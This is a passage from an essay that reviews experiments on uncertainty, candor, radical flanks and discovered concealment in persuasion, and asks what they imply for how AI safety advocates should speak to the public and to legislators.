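Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts such as an unemployment figure or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the number, while others also saw a range or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment ran in a real article about the labor market on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty in both forms. A numerical range reduced their trust in the number and its source very little, while the vague sentence reduced it somewhat more.

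Stating uncertainty precisely helps less when the worst case is unknown. In 2019 Lauren Howe and colleagues gave Americans predictions of sea-level rise. People were more likely to accept the central estimate when it came with a best case and a worst case, but this benefit disappeared when the scientists also said that storm surges could make the damage worse by an unpredictable amount. James Hansen's complaint about the 2007 climate report concerned this kind of uncertainty, and AI researchers face even more of it.

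Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed dozens of experiments for a 2020 article and found that error ranges usually did no harm and sometimes helped, while reports that scientists disagreed tended to reduce trust or belief. This is a problem for AI safety advocates, because a listener who hears 1% from one expert and 95% from another may conclude that nobody knows anything, even if one researcher who says "between 10% and 20%" may sound careful. The results for measured facts, such as unemployment figures, also may not apply to estimates of extinction risk, which are mostly personal judgment.

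The best evidence on why candor might be worthwhile despite its drawbacks comes from research on vaccines. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues described a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine to more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read vague reassurances, while others read clear information, either favorable or unfavorable. Clear unfavorable information made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more attractive.

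An organization would keep quiet about a vaccine's drawbacks if it cared only about this month's vaccinations, but would disclose them if it expected to need the public's trust again. An adviser faces a similar choice about whether to tell a legislator that a bill is far too weak. Saying so might lose a vote now but make the adviser's next warning more believable. Petersen's experiment measured trust immediately, though, so it does not show how long the gain lasts.

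### Radical groups and moderate ones

Sociologists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It could make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison, or discredit them by association.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Everyone read about a moderate group, and some also read about a second group in the same movement. The second group had moderate or radical goals and used peaceful or extreme tactics, such as destroying property. The extreme tactics increased support for the moderate group, because it looked less radical by comparison and people identified with it more. Radical goals alone did not have this effect.

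That last result matters for AI because groups such as ControlAI and MIRI have a radical goal, a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, and pursue it with meetings and books. The experiments give little reason to expect that their demands will make moderate groups more or less popular. But the experiments measured support for organizations, and a call for a ban could still change which policies seem normal.

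This comparison leaves out the drawbacks of extreme tactics. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people were less supportive of movements that blocked highways or damaged property. Such tactics may therefore help moderates while hurting the radicals and perhaps their shared cause. The fictional groups in the 2022 study were also clearly separate, but real groups are harder to tell apart, as PauseAI found after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

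Field evidence is somewhat encouraging for moderates. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek of Social Change Lab and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This wasn't a randomized experiment, so something else could have caused both changes.

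Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomized test with real news. The researchers collected mainstream British articles about disruptive environmental protests and picked 100 at random, favoring those with more readers. They showed each article to about 26 people and compared the 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing. The readers considered the environment a more important issue than the comparison group did, and the effects on their other attitudes were mixed but mainly positive. Using a hundred real articles is much better than using one invented story. But most people already know the environmental cause and its organizations, while a protest about superintelligence might be the first thing a reader hears on the subject.

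### When people discover what was left out

Few experiments examine what happens when an audience finds out that an advocate was hiding something. The closest evidence comes from business negotiations and corporate publicity.

Todd Rogers and colleagues (2017) studied paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. For example, a buyer asks whether a company's sales will grow next year, and the seller, who expects them to stay flat, answers that they have grown steadily for ten years. Sellers who paltered thought it more ethical than lying, but buyers who learned the truth judged it about as harshly as a lie and were less willing to deal with the seller again.

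This result bears directly on the 2023 argument over whether omission is lying. An adviser who answers "layoffs" when a legislator asks about the movement's greatest worry may feel innocent, because layoffs are a real worry, but the legislator is unlikely to agree. The result applies less well to omissions when nobody has asked.

Deception may also be harder to forgive than other bad behavior. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow (2006) had people play a game over several rounds in which they could entrust money to a partner. Trust recovered when a partner who had kept the money started behaving well, but it never fully recovered if the partner had also made false promises, even after an apology and a new promise. The game involved small sums and lasted less than an hour, but it is one of the few experiments to follow trust over several encounters.

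In a 2007 experiment, Michael Pfau and colleagues showed people messages from groups that had public-spirited names but were secretly funded by corporations. The messages changed opinions in the corporations' favor. When participants learned who was behind the groups, the effect reversed and the corporations' reputations suffered. Humans First was less deceptive than these groups, but conservatives who read about its origins in a newspaper were in a similar position to the participants who learned about the sponsors.

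None of these studies compares discovered concealment with early candor in politics. An experiment that did would need at least three groups: one that hears an advocate's full view at the start, one that hears a milder version and never learns more, and one that hears the milder version and learns the full view later. If the second group supported the advocate's bill most and the third least, the value of moderation would depend on the chance of discovery. Suppose moderation raises support by 10 points if the full view stays hidden and lowers it by 30 if the view is exposed. Moderation would then increase support on average only if the chance of exposure were below one in four. The chance is probably higher than that in Washington, where staff change jobs and reporters read funding records.

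### Legislators and long relationships

Nearly all of these experiments tested one message on ordinary citizens who had no reason to remember it. Legislators, by contrast, hear from many advocates, know that each one wants something, have staff who can check claims, and must defend their votes. A blunt warning that puts citizens off might therefore make legislators want to hear more, or the reverse.

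*Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026) polled 102 British MPs about AI and ran a randomized test of arguments about AI on the public. A poll can show what MPs think now, but not which argument would change their minds.

Researchers have run randomized trials with legislators. In a 2018 study by Adam Zelizer, randomly chosen members of an American state legislature received briefings on bills and were more likely to co-sponsor those bills. Zelizer, Matthew Camp and Michael Schwam-Baird later reported four field experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures that found no effect. An AI safety group could copy these designs to compare blunt briefings with milder ones. It would have to give half of the legislators the briefing it considered worse, and publish the result.

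Even that trial would cover only one legislative session. Eisenhower's science advisers built up influence over several years, and Nixon did not abolish their committee until more than two years after Garwin's testimony. Researchers can't randomly assign advisers to be candid with a president for a decade and then measure how many keep their access.
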